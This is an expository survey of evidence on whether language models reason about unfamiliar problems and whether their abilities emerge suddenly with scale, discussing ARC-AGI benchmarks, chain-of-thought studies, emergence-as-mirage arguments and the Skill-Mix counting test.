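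Tests of newer models on other tasks don't settle the matter. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026), GPT-5-mini, o4-mini and four other models completed 846 word analogies. These use words in their ordinary meanings, so a model can draw on associations it has already learned. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, among other models, on altered problems. It found that models responded more to how a problem looked than to what it required, as GPT-4 had done with the misleading stories. The models answered with extended reasoning switched off, so the result doesn't apply to their best performance.

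*ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) comes closest to a recent test. Its 200 visual puzzles represent everyday objects and physical processes as changes on a coloured grid. In one, teal squares stand for ice and red squares for hot water. Where they touch, the ice melts and both turn into blue squares of cold water, with the total number of squares unchanged. GPT 5.2, the best of four models, solved 48.3% of the puzzles with up to twelve attempts at each. Undergraduates solved 58.4% with a single attempt at each.

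The gap is evidence that distant analogies remained difficult for fairly recent models, but that evidence is weaker than it looks from the scores. One researcher marked all the answers by hand. The researchers also left each model's reasoning at its default setting, which may be why Claude Opus 4.5 solved only 7.2%. A wrong answer can come from colouring a square wrongly after finding the right analogy.

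Chen and colleagues partly separated these steps by asking the models to name the object or process behind each puzzle. On the pulley puzzles, GPT 5.2 never gave the right name and solved none, while Gemini 3 Pro gave it every time and solved two-thirds.

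## Step-by-step reasoning on unfamiliar problems

In several of the analogy experiments, models had little or no room to write out their steps, which may partly explain their low scores. An invented game shows why steps help. A counter starts at 4. A red card doubles it, a blue card adds 3, and any total above 10 resets it to 1. What number is the counter on after red, blue, red, blue, red?

A model that has to answer at once must work through all five cards in the single calculation that produces its next token, and that calculation has a fixed number of stages. A model that writes out its steps can handle one card at a time. The counter goes to 8, then to 11, which resets it to 1, then to 2, 5 and 10. When the model reaches the third card, the 1 is already in its input, so it doesn't have to work out the first two cards again. But mistakes stay in the input too. If the model writes that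 8 plus 3 is 10, the counter doesn't reset at that step, and the model ends at 8 instead of 10 even if it handles the other three cards correctly.

### From a prompting trick to reasoning models

Jason Wei, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues at Google introduced this method in 2022, in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put a few solved problems in the prompt and wrote out the steps before each answer. With eight such examples, Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM solved about 57% of a set of school math word problems, compared with about 18% when the examples gave only the answers.

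"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" tested whether writing out steps improved results only because the models produced more output. Models that printed a row of dots instead of the steps did about as well as models that answered directly, and so did models that wrote their reasoning after the answer. The steps therefore helped because of what they contained and because they came before the answer.

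Reasoning models, from OpenAI's o1 onwards, write out reasoning steps without being prompted to. Training them works best on problems whose answers a program can check. This is one reason to ask how far the skill extends beyond the kinds of problems that developers chose to reward.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that language models' step-by-step reasoning did not extend very far. They used four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise gradually without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three discs need 7 moves and ten need 1,023.

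"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with versions that did not reason at length. The ordinary versions did as well or better on easy puzzles, and the reasoning versions did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain puzzle size, every model's accuracy fell to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. Including the solution procedure in the prompt barely helped.

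The best-known reply was Alex Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Lawsen wrote it with Claude, partly as a joke, and later acknowledged errors in it, but two of its points are easy to check. The first is that the models had to print every move. Fifteen discs need 32,767 moves, and at around ten tokens each, that is over 300,000 tokens, several times what the models could write. The second is that models could supply a short program that prints the moves when Lawsen asked for one.

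Second, some versions of the river-crossing puzzle had no solution. In this puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat, with restrictions on who may be left with whom. Six or more pairs can't all cross under these rules in a boat that holds three people, but the Apple researchers had counted the models' answers to the unsolvable versions as failures.

Neither point explains the whole collapse. The models were already failing at about ten discs, where the full list of moves would have fitted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could also produce the 31 moves for five discs, but it failed a river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

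Scoring explains some of the remaining collapse, because a solution counted only if every move was right. A solver with a 99.9% chance of getting each move right, independently of the others, would complete 1,023 moves about 36% of the time (0.999¹⁰²³). At 99% per move, it would do so about 0.003% of the time. A small, constant error rate can therefore produce a steep collapse, though the collapse would still matter to anyone who needs a thousand correct steps.

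These puzzles are also a poor test of reasoning on unfamiliar problems, because programming textbooks have used the Tower of Hanoi for decades. A model that writes a correct program for fifteen discs has probably recalled a known solution.

### Grids with unfamiliar rules

François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019 so that solvers could not rely on recall. Each task has its own rule, which the solver must infer from a few pairs of coloured grids and then apply to a new grid.

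Suppose a puzzle gives three examples, each with two grids. The first grid contains several shapes and a coloured dot in one corner. The second contains only one of the shapes, in the colour of the dot. In the first two examples, the shape that remains is both the largest and the only one with a hole. In the third, it has a hole but is not the largest. The rule must therefore be to keep the shape with the hole and give it the dot's colour. A solver who settled on "keep the largest" after two examples has to abandon that rule after the third.

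Most approaches scored below 20% on the test until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the series. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, got about 20% with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did so well that ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, told readers of *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) to update all their intuitions about what AI could do. ARC-AGI-2, which appeared in March 2025, kept the format, but its tasks involved several rules at once and took people about 300 seconds on average instead of 30. By late 2026, ARC Prize listed scores of up to 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second.

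ARC Prize itself doubts that these scores reflect only reasoning about new rules. Its launch paper for the next test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains how a company could prepare a model without seeing the private tasks. The company could have a model invent and solve new grid tasks, check the solutions by program, and train on the successful chains of thought. After millions of tasks, few rules would still be unfamiliar. As evidence that something like this has happened, the paper reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, matching the colours in ARC's own files. The model had received the grids as numbers, and the prompt neither named the test nor gave any colours.

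The slip shows that the model had learned from ARC material, but not that Google trained it on look-alike tasks, since the public tasks are all over the web. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) is better evidence of what practice alone can do. The company reports that a model with only 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC data, solved about 76% of the first version's public evaluation tasks and scored about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. The model was trained on no essays or textbooks, so its success must come from practice on grids of this kind.

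### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the grid tasks with small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the keys, the rules or the goal.

In a made-up game of this kind, one key might slide a yellow square until it hits something, and a red bar might shrink with every move. The square cannot pass through a gap in a wall until it touches a blue patch that changes its shape. The player has to discover these rules, guess that the goal is the far side of the wall, and get the square there before the bar runs out. A later level might add a second patch that reverses the keys. The difficulty is meant to come from combining rules learned on earlier levels, which this report calls composition.

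The designers also checked the games for novelty. If one program could solve two of them and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar.

Solving a game is not enough for a good score, because the test also counts actions. If a person needs h actions for a level and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is

min(1.15, h/a)²

A model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 therefore gets (10/100)², or 1%. In practice, it would rarely get that far, because ARC Prize ends an attempt at five times the median human count. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) shows why there is a penalty. It describes a program that kept a map of every screen it had reached and systematically tried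 new moves. Without any training, the program solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels in an early version of the benchmark.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the fifth 5/15. A model that completes only the first three levels, in as many actions as a person takes, scores 6/15, or 40%. If it takes twice as many actions, each of those levels is worth a quarter as much, so it scores 10% despite completing three of the five levels.

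ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. The number h comes from the median player among those who finished the level, or the slower of the middle two if an even number finished. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48%. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but an average well below 100% is likely because h excludes people who never finished the level and would score zero on it.

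### From under 1% to nearly 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Progress was slow at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Scores then rose very quickly.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
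| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

ARC Prize does not name the harness beside the November scores. It lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, which matches the Provider Adapter result, so the later scores probably come from that harness too. They should not be compared with the 62.7% score.

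A harness is the software that controls what information a model receives and keeps during a test, and which actions it can take. ARC Prize at first wanted only a minimal harness, with good reason, because a harness can contain strategies that people worked out, and a high score then partly measures their reasoning. Researchers at Duke University built a harness of this kind for Claude Opus 4.6 after studying three of the public games. It raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game the score was 0% with or without it.

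OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) makes a different criticism, that the official set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and short notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the set-up also dropped the oldest parts. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarizes the model's long history. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output.

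These settings gave the model memory but no hints about the games. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted the distinction. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings open to every customer, as long as ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost. The article's headline comparison is unsound because OpenAI's 38.3% comes from the public games, while Opus 5's 30.2% comes from the harder private ones. Under the official set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the private ones.

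ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses that the organization was using by September. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model selects, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations. With the Standard harness, Astra's score depended heavily on how much reasoning it was allowed. It scored 38.6% at medium effort, for about $48,000, and 62.7% at maximum effort, for about $26,000. Maximum effort cost less because Astra needed fewer moves. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every setting from medium upwards, for under $20,000.

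*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) bases the claim in its title on this gap. The harness clearly matters, but it cannot be the whole cause, because GPT-5.6 Sol had the same kind of memory in OpenAI's July experiment and reached only 38.3% on easier games. Astra also used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels, and it described the games to itself in compact logical rules and its own shorthand.

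The Standard harness gives every company's model the same arrangement, so 62.7% is the fairer score for comparing models. The 99.9% score seems more relevant to whether a model can work out an unfamiliar game, because human players also keep their plans from one move to the next.

### Practice on the genre

A model can be tested on a game it has never seen and still have trained on hundreds of similar ones. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that the company may have trained it on similar puzzles. Anthropic has not explained the model's gain on the benchmark.

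Some evidence comes from Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4, level with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. Its gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move, so it must have recognised the type of puzzle rather than learned the rules by playing. It did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

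Greg Kamradt, who helped create ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad game could be an isolated setback, and that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole. Two puzzles are too few to show how general the improvement was. The difference between the two tests is stronger evidence, though one person's private collection may also be harder or use a less sensitive scale.

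ARC Prize's own results support the same conclusion. In November 2026, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash showed a similar pattern in September. Little of what these models learned about inferring rules from grids carried over to ARC-AGI-3's games, in which they had to find the evidence themselves. The games also require memory and exploration, so practice on the old format is only one possible explanation for the gap.

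Practice is different from copying, and human testers have also had practice. Someone who has played video games will quickly guess that a shrinking bar means limited time. But if the gains depend on practice with a genre, a high score on ARC-AGI-3 is weak evidence of how well a model would reason about, say, an inheritance dispute under an unfamiliar legal code. Researchers can fully control practice only in small models that they train on invented tasks.

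### Problems that nobody has solved

Open problems in mathematics have no known answers for a model to learn through practice. Epoch AI, a research institute, built its FrontierMath Erdős test from 68 such problems associated with Paul Erdős, a mathematician who left hundreds of questions for others to solve. A run with a fixed budget solved two of them, or about 3%.

There were only two successes, but each is a new piece of mathematics. Because the 66 failures are also reported, readers can calculate a success rate, which they can't do from announcements of single breakthroughs. The fixed budget prevents anyone from trying until something works.

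A problem listed as open may already have a published solution that few people have noticed. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that the model had found existing papers he did not know about. That was useful retrieval, but the model had not produced new solutions. Specialists have to search the literature before crediting a model with a new solution, and they can miss papers, as Bloom did.

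A proof must also be correct, and one way to check it is to write it in Lean, a language in which a program verifies every step. This check is very reliable for the statement as written in Lean. People still have to confirm that the statement means the same as the original problem, since a small error in a definition can turn a hard question into an easy one.

The largest release so far is a set of 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, which OpenAI published in October 2026 with the announcement *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with Lean proofs, so anyone can check the logic of those results. OpenAI warns that the other results could contain errors. Lean does not establish whether a result is new or important, and mathematicians will need a long time to read 722 papers. The total also leaves out failed attempts, and outsiders cannot rerun the model to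 estimate how many there were.

Other claims have even less support. OpenAI says in passing, in its article about game scores, that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture. According to this conjecture, if a network stays connected after losing any one link, some collection of loops covers each link exactly twice. In November 2026, the blogger thezvi mentioned in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* a claim that someone had used Claude to produce a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He had not yet discussed it in detail. A remark like this is a reason to look for the proof and its exact formal statement, but it isn't evidence that either is right.

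### How far each test rules out copying

The tests differ in what a model could have taken from its training text.

| Test | Could the model have seen the solution? | Could it have practised the type? |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Yes, as a general procedure | Yes |
| Private ARC-AGI-1 and 2 tasks | Unlikely | Yes, perhaps on millions of similar tasks |
| Private ARC-AGI-3 games | Unlikely | Yes, since the previews of July 2025 |
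| Witness | Unlikely while it stays private | Partly |
| Open problems | Only if experts overlooked a paper | Yes, on known proofs and methods |

The answer for the ARC tests is "unlikely" rather than "no" because ARC Prize runs commercial models on what it calls a semi-private set. Each run sends the games to a company's servers, and the launch paper acknowledges a small risk that they leak.

Open problems give the best protection against copying a whole answer, but they are weaker evidence that the reasoning was unfamiliar, since a proof may apply a standard method to a question that few people had tried. The games are better evidence of unfamiliar reasoning. Many people could solve each one in ten minutes, but the player has to work out the rules from its own moves, and researchers can see from the record of those moves when it changed its approach. That record is easier to interpret than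 the accompanying written reasoning, which may not reflect what produced a move.

Specialists can better judge whether a model copied a proof by tracing each step to the literature. If every lemma is known and only their combination is new, the model has still composed something, as when it combines results from two papers that nobody had read together. If one lemma has no close precedent, copying is a much weaker explanation. This work is slow and requires people who know the field well enough to recognise an old idea in new notation.

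## Whether the abilities appear suddenly as models grow

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose suddenly, from under 1% to nearly 100% in eight months, but this rise can't be attributed to size alone. The models at either end of it came from different companies and differed in much more than size. To isolate the effect of size, researchers train a family of models in the same way at several sizes, give every model the same test, and plot the scores against the number of parameters or the amount of computation used in training. This plot is called a scaling curve. The GPT-3 family, for example, had eight models ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on 300 billion tokens.

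The average error in predicting the next token falls smoothly as models grow. The evidence for emergence in the narrow sense is that scores on particular tests sometimes don't improve smoothly.

### Near chance, then a sharp rise

Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of simple arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers, until they reached 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Writing out a chain of thought began to help with math word problems only at around 70 to 100 billion parameters.

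The researchers also examined the 210 tests in BIG-Bench, a collection built by many research groups, and judged 67 of them to be emergent. Analogy was among the topics with the highest share of emergent tests. Scores on judging analogical similarity and understanding fables rose above chance only with PaLM, but scores on a test of abstract narrative understanding improved smoothly. No model at the time beat chance on the ARC grid puzzles. Later models have solved nearly all of those puzzles, so scores that stay flat as models grow are weak evidence that models can't gain an ability.

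The thresholds also depend on how developers train a model. PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tests where GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion had not, possibly because it had better training data. If an ability emerges at 100 billion parameters in one family of models, another family trained differently may therefore need far fewer.

### How marking can create a jump

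In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the way researchers mark the answers. Suppose a task has L steps, and a model gets each step right with probability p. As with the moves in the Tower of Hanoi, these chances multiply. If the marker gives credit only when every step is right, the expected score is

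pᴸ

With ten steps, a steady improvement in each step produces a steep rise in the score.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number right out of ten | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

To connect this with size, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the error per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, according to (N/c)^α, where c is positive and α is negative. The error is −log p, so p is exp(−error), and the score for the whole task is

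exp(−L × (N/c)^α)

Errors add up across steps, so to reach the same score on a ten-step task as on a one-step task, a model needs one-tenth the error per step. Scores on long tasks therefore stay near zero while the model is already improving, and rise only later.

Short tests can hide this early progress. A model that gets each step right half the time completes all ten steps about 0.1% of the time, so it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test. Schaeffer and colleagues checked both effects with four GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, the jump became a smooth rise. When they marked whole answers but asked many more questions, even the smallest model did slightly better than chance.

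The formula assumes that the steps are independent, so a mistake in one doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this is untrue. A model's mistakes often cluster in particular problems. A model that gets every step right in 80% of problems, and every step wrong in the rest, also has a p of 0.80, but it completes 80% of the problems instead of the 11% the formula predicts. A reasoning model may also correct a wrong step. The formula shows how gradual progress can produce a jump, but it doesn't reliably predict the size of the jump on a real task.

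Even a jump that comes entirely from strict marking can matter to users. Someone who wants a ten-step tax calculation needs the final figure to be right, and nine correct steps may be useless to them. They would do better to work out the tax themselves than to rely on a model that succeeds 11% of the time, but if it succeeded 90% of the time, they might let it do the work and check the result. Their use of the model could change abruptly, even though someone who had measured the individual steps would have foreseen the improvement.

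### What marking leaves unexplained

Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities labelled in BIG-Bench appeared under one of two kinds of marking, exact match or multiple choice. Both are very common ways to mark a test, which makes the figure less impressive, and it would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench tests that used them.

The formula for several steps also doesn't apply to a multiple-choice question, where the answer can be a single letter. The marking is still all-or-nothing, because the model gets credit only if it gives the right option the highest probability. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities were from the right answer, the jumps disappeared.

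However, a smooth measure does not always show when a jump will come. Wei and colleagues had already examined six emergent tests and found that the probability of the right answer improved even while scores stayed near chance. In the three multiple-choice tests among them, the probabilities of right and wrong answers moved together in the smaller models and separated only at the size where scores rose. Tracking only the right answer's probability would have shown steady progress, but not when it would overtake the others. Scores on three tests with written answers also still jumped when the researchers gave partial credit.

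In an interview with Stanford HAI, Schaeffer said that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. This is a stronger claim than the paper's conclusion that some claimed abilities appear to be mirages, which does not rule out real ones.

### Differences between training runs

A scaling curve usually has only one model at each size, because large models are expensive to train. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained many models at each size, changing only the random seed, a number that determines a model's starting weights and the order of its training data.

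In an addition experiment, 200 small models of each size were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. As size increased, the share of successful models generally grew gradually, but the most common score jumped.

This matters when a curve has only one model per size. Suppose successful models score 90% and failed ones 5%, and the chance of success rises from 30% to 50% to 70% over three sizes. The average score rises fairly evenly, from about 31% to 48% to 65%. But someone who trains one model at each size might get scores of 5%, 5% and 90%, and conclude that the ability appeared at the largest size. With different seeds, they might have found it at the smallest size.

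Strict marking doesn't explain the two groups. Zhao and colleagues also measured each model's error on the token it found hardest in each answer, which can change gradually, and the models still fell into two groups. Size also mattered. In one set of models, none with fewer than three layers could handle the longer numbers, and successful models appeared abruptly at three. Most models succeeded only at larger sizes, so a single curve can jump at a size well above the minimum needed to learn the task.

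The evidence from an existing language model is more limited. Zhao and colleagues reset parts of the final layers of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to new random weights, then continued training the model on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions. Of 80 versions, some scored close to 0% on MMLU and the others scored 25% or more. Guessing gives 25%, so the main difference was whether a version had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. Versions with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored around or above 25%, but they split into the same two groups when the mixture contained fewer MMLU questions. The paper reports 80 runs for each mixture in one place, but 20 for some of the larger model's runs in another.

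### Attention patterns and small models

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the change inside a model that produces a sudden jump in ability. They studied Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds at each size.

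The four simple tasks were to finish repeating a string of numbers, continue a numbered list, complete a word that had appeared earlier in the text, and work out which of two people received something. At 160 million parameters and above, all ten models learned to repeat the string, while some smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied with the seed. The probability of the right token stayed low for much of training, then rose abruptly between two saved copies. Since this probability is a continuous measure, strict marking cannot have caused the rise.

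The rise came when the model learned certain attention patterns. Attention determines how much each earlier token contributes to the calculation at the current position, and each layer has several attention heads that do this separately. To repeat a string, one head might attend to the previous token and another to the matching place in the first copy.

To test whether these attention patterns caused the improvement, the researchers took the patterns from the first saved copy that could do the task and inserted them into the copy just before it. Replacing the patterns in up to 16 heads gave the earlier copy most of the improvement. This is good evidence that the attention patterns were limiting the model, but weaker evidence that nothing else was needed, because the earlier copy was from the same training run and may already have learned the other parts.

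The model also learned to solve different examples of the same task at different times. Its score on a benchmark that averages hundreds of examples could therefore rise gradually even if it learned each one abruptly.

Baherwani and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to larger models or more sophisticated abilities. Writing an argued essay probably depends on many patterns, and a frontier model may have learned most of them long before anyone tests it. The results from small models do show that real jumps can happen and that chance can affect when they happen. To find out how often such jumps happen in frontier models, researchers would need several full training runs at each size, which would be extremely expensive.

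### Predicting an ability before it appears

Developers can predict a larger model's average error from smaller models, but predicting its abilities is harder. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found a usable trend in models with as few as 4 million parameters when they tried 256 combinations of training settings at each size, but saw no trend with only four. They cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tests improve reliably with scale.

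Lourie and colleagues rely on evidence that models with the same error on the same training data have the same abilities. The results with Qwen suggest that this may not hold near a threshold, because the versions of Qwen split into separate groups on MMLU even though their training errors formed a single group.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) is the clearest recent success in predicting an ability, though it predicts when the ability appears during training, not what size of model will have it. Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language and watched for an attention head that attends to the previous token, which develops before models learn to continue a repeated sequence. That ability appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps, and watching for this head gave a median of 975 steps' warning. A rule based on the model's overall error gave only 50.

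Howe then tested the forecasting rule, unchanged, on new models. The ability appeared within the predicted 300-step window in all 10 models of a different width and in 9 of 10 trained on a different artificial language. Howe also built a language in which attending to the previous token was useful for another reason. The rule wrongly predicted the ability in all 10 models that had no way to learn it from that language. A stricter rule, which also required early signs of the ability in the model's output, gave no false alarms.

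The result is impressive for a single-author preprint, but the method works only when researchers already know which change inside a model comes before the ability. Nobody has identified such a change for planning a plot or answering an objection.

### Why essays and stories have almost no scaling curves

Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities includes no test of writing essays or stories, and its tests on fables and narratives measure reading. A program can check arithmetic answers, but testing essay writing would require people to judge many texts from each size of model. The teachers rated both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 above students, but because both models already write well, we can't tell from these ratings at what size the ability began.

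The effects of size and training are also hard to separate. A small model without post-training may fail because it continues the instructions instead of writing the essay. After post-training, it can do much better than expected for its size. Wei and colleagues cite a case in which human raters preferred a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to much larger models.

The choice of measure can also make improvements in writing look sudden. The study of law professors used the Bradley–Terry model, which converts a difference in strength into a win rate. Suppose a language model starts 3 points weaker than a human writer and gains 1.5 points with each increase in size. Its win rate against the writer would rise from 5% to 18%, 50%, 82% and 95%. The middle of that curve looks like a sudden leap, although the language model improved by the same amount each time. Schaeffer and colleagues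 knew of no study on whether people's judgements themselves have thresholds.

We therefore have no good basis for saying whether essay writing or storytelling is emergent in the narrow sense. The evidence is somewhat better for analogy and step-by-step reasoning, because researchers have measured them across model sizes, though mostly in models from 2022 and earlier.

A useful plot of storytelling ability against model size would show both a strict measure, the share of stories with no contradictions, and a gradual one, the average number of contradictions per story. If a model keeps each of the 45 pairs of facts in a ten-fact story consistent 95% of the time, and the pairs are independent, about 10% of its stories will have no contradictions, and the average will be 2.25 per story. At 99%, about 64% will have none, and the average will be 0.45. The strict measure matters because a reader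 who notices even one contradiction may reject the plot.

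## Experiments on combining known skills in new ways

A scaling curve shows when models begin to succeed at a task, but not whether they assemble their answers from parts or repeat something similar from their training text. Researchers can test this by asking for combinations of skills so numerous or so rare that the training text can contain only a few of them. They can also train a model on text they wrote themselves, so that they know exactly which combinations the text contains.

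### Counting combinations

Arora and Goyal (2023) give a theoretical version of the counting argument in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*. They assume that understanding a short text takes a few randomly chosen basic skills, such as working out whom a pronoun refers to. Suppose there are 10,000 such skills. A large training corpus can illustrate each of them many times, but there are about 400 trillion ways to choose four of them. A model that could handle even a tenth of those combinations would almost certainly handle many it had never seen.

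*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) turned this argument into a test. It lists 101 skills from logic, rhetoric and the study of how people understand other minds, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing. A program picks k skills and one topic at random, and the model has to write about the topic in at most k − 1 sentences, using all k skills.

In one task, GPT-4 had to write three sentences about dueling that showed self-serving bias, a metaphor, a statistical syllogism (reasoning from what is true of most members of a group) and common knowledge of physics. It wrote as a boastful duelist whose victory in "this dance with steel" was as certain as an object's fall. He was nimble, like most duelists of his reputation, and only uneven ground could defeat him. The answer showed all four skills but was four sentences long. GPT-4 corrected the length when asked to check its answer. The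 researchers tried some four-skill tasks themselves and took more than seven minutes on each.

With N skills and T topics, the number of possible tasks is

C(N, k) × T

For five skills, that is 79,208,745 × 100, or about 7.9 billion combinations. This number is not decisive on its own, because Yu and colleagues estimate that a large public collection of training text contains up to 50 billion sentences, enough for every combination to appear. The argument also depends on the skills being rare.

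After removing the 17 most common skills, they estimated that the average skill appears in at most 1.44% of short passages and the average topic in at most 0.22%. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of passages with a particular set of five skills and a particular topic is at most

0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × (5 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 0.07

At most about 7% of the five-skill combinations and about 0.1% of the six-skill combinations should therefore appear in the text. The same formula gives an upper limit of nearly five passages per four-skill combination, so a correct answer with four skills could still be a copy.

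GPT-4 earned full marks on the following shares of the tasks, with GPT-4 also doing the grading.

| Skills to combine | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard marking | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| No credit for a skill the answer names | 91% | 63% | 45% | 24% | 19% |
| Same rule, without the common skills | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |

On the strictest version, GPT-4 succeeded on 12% of five-skill tasks. Even if it had copied every combination in the training text, copying could explain only seven of those twelve percentage points. Yu and colleagues therefore claim that more than a third of its successes combined skills and a topic in a way it had not seen. They found no similar evidence for any other model they tested.

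### Problems with the count

The strictest version uses a small sample. The researchers drew 100 combinations for each k, and only about 39% of sets of five contain none of the 17 common skills. If they filtered the original hundred, 12% means about five successes, and the difference between 12% and 7% is about two successes. Each success was also the best of three attempts. The result for six skills probably comes from only about three successes, but it is stronger evidence because almost any success with six skills would be new.

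Skills also tend to occur together. Political speeches, for example, may combine a metaphor, a red herring and an appeal to popularity within a few lines far more often than the separate frequencies of these skills would suggest. Yu and colleagues checked only whether pairs of skills occur independently. If clustering made the average five-skill combination twice as common as they estimated, copying could account for all of GPT-4's successes with five skills. For copying to account for its successes with six, clustering would have to make the average combination about 80 times as common as estimated.

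The marks are uncertain too. Llama-2 70B earned full marks on 28% of two-skill tasks when GPT-4 graded them, and on 90% when it graded its own work. On five-skill tasks, GPT-4 scored 36% by its own grading and 63% by Llama's, so it graded itself more strictly than Llama did. Human graders would not easily resolve this, because when five researchers graded some of the answers, they differed from one another more than their average differed from GPT-4's marks.

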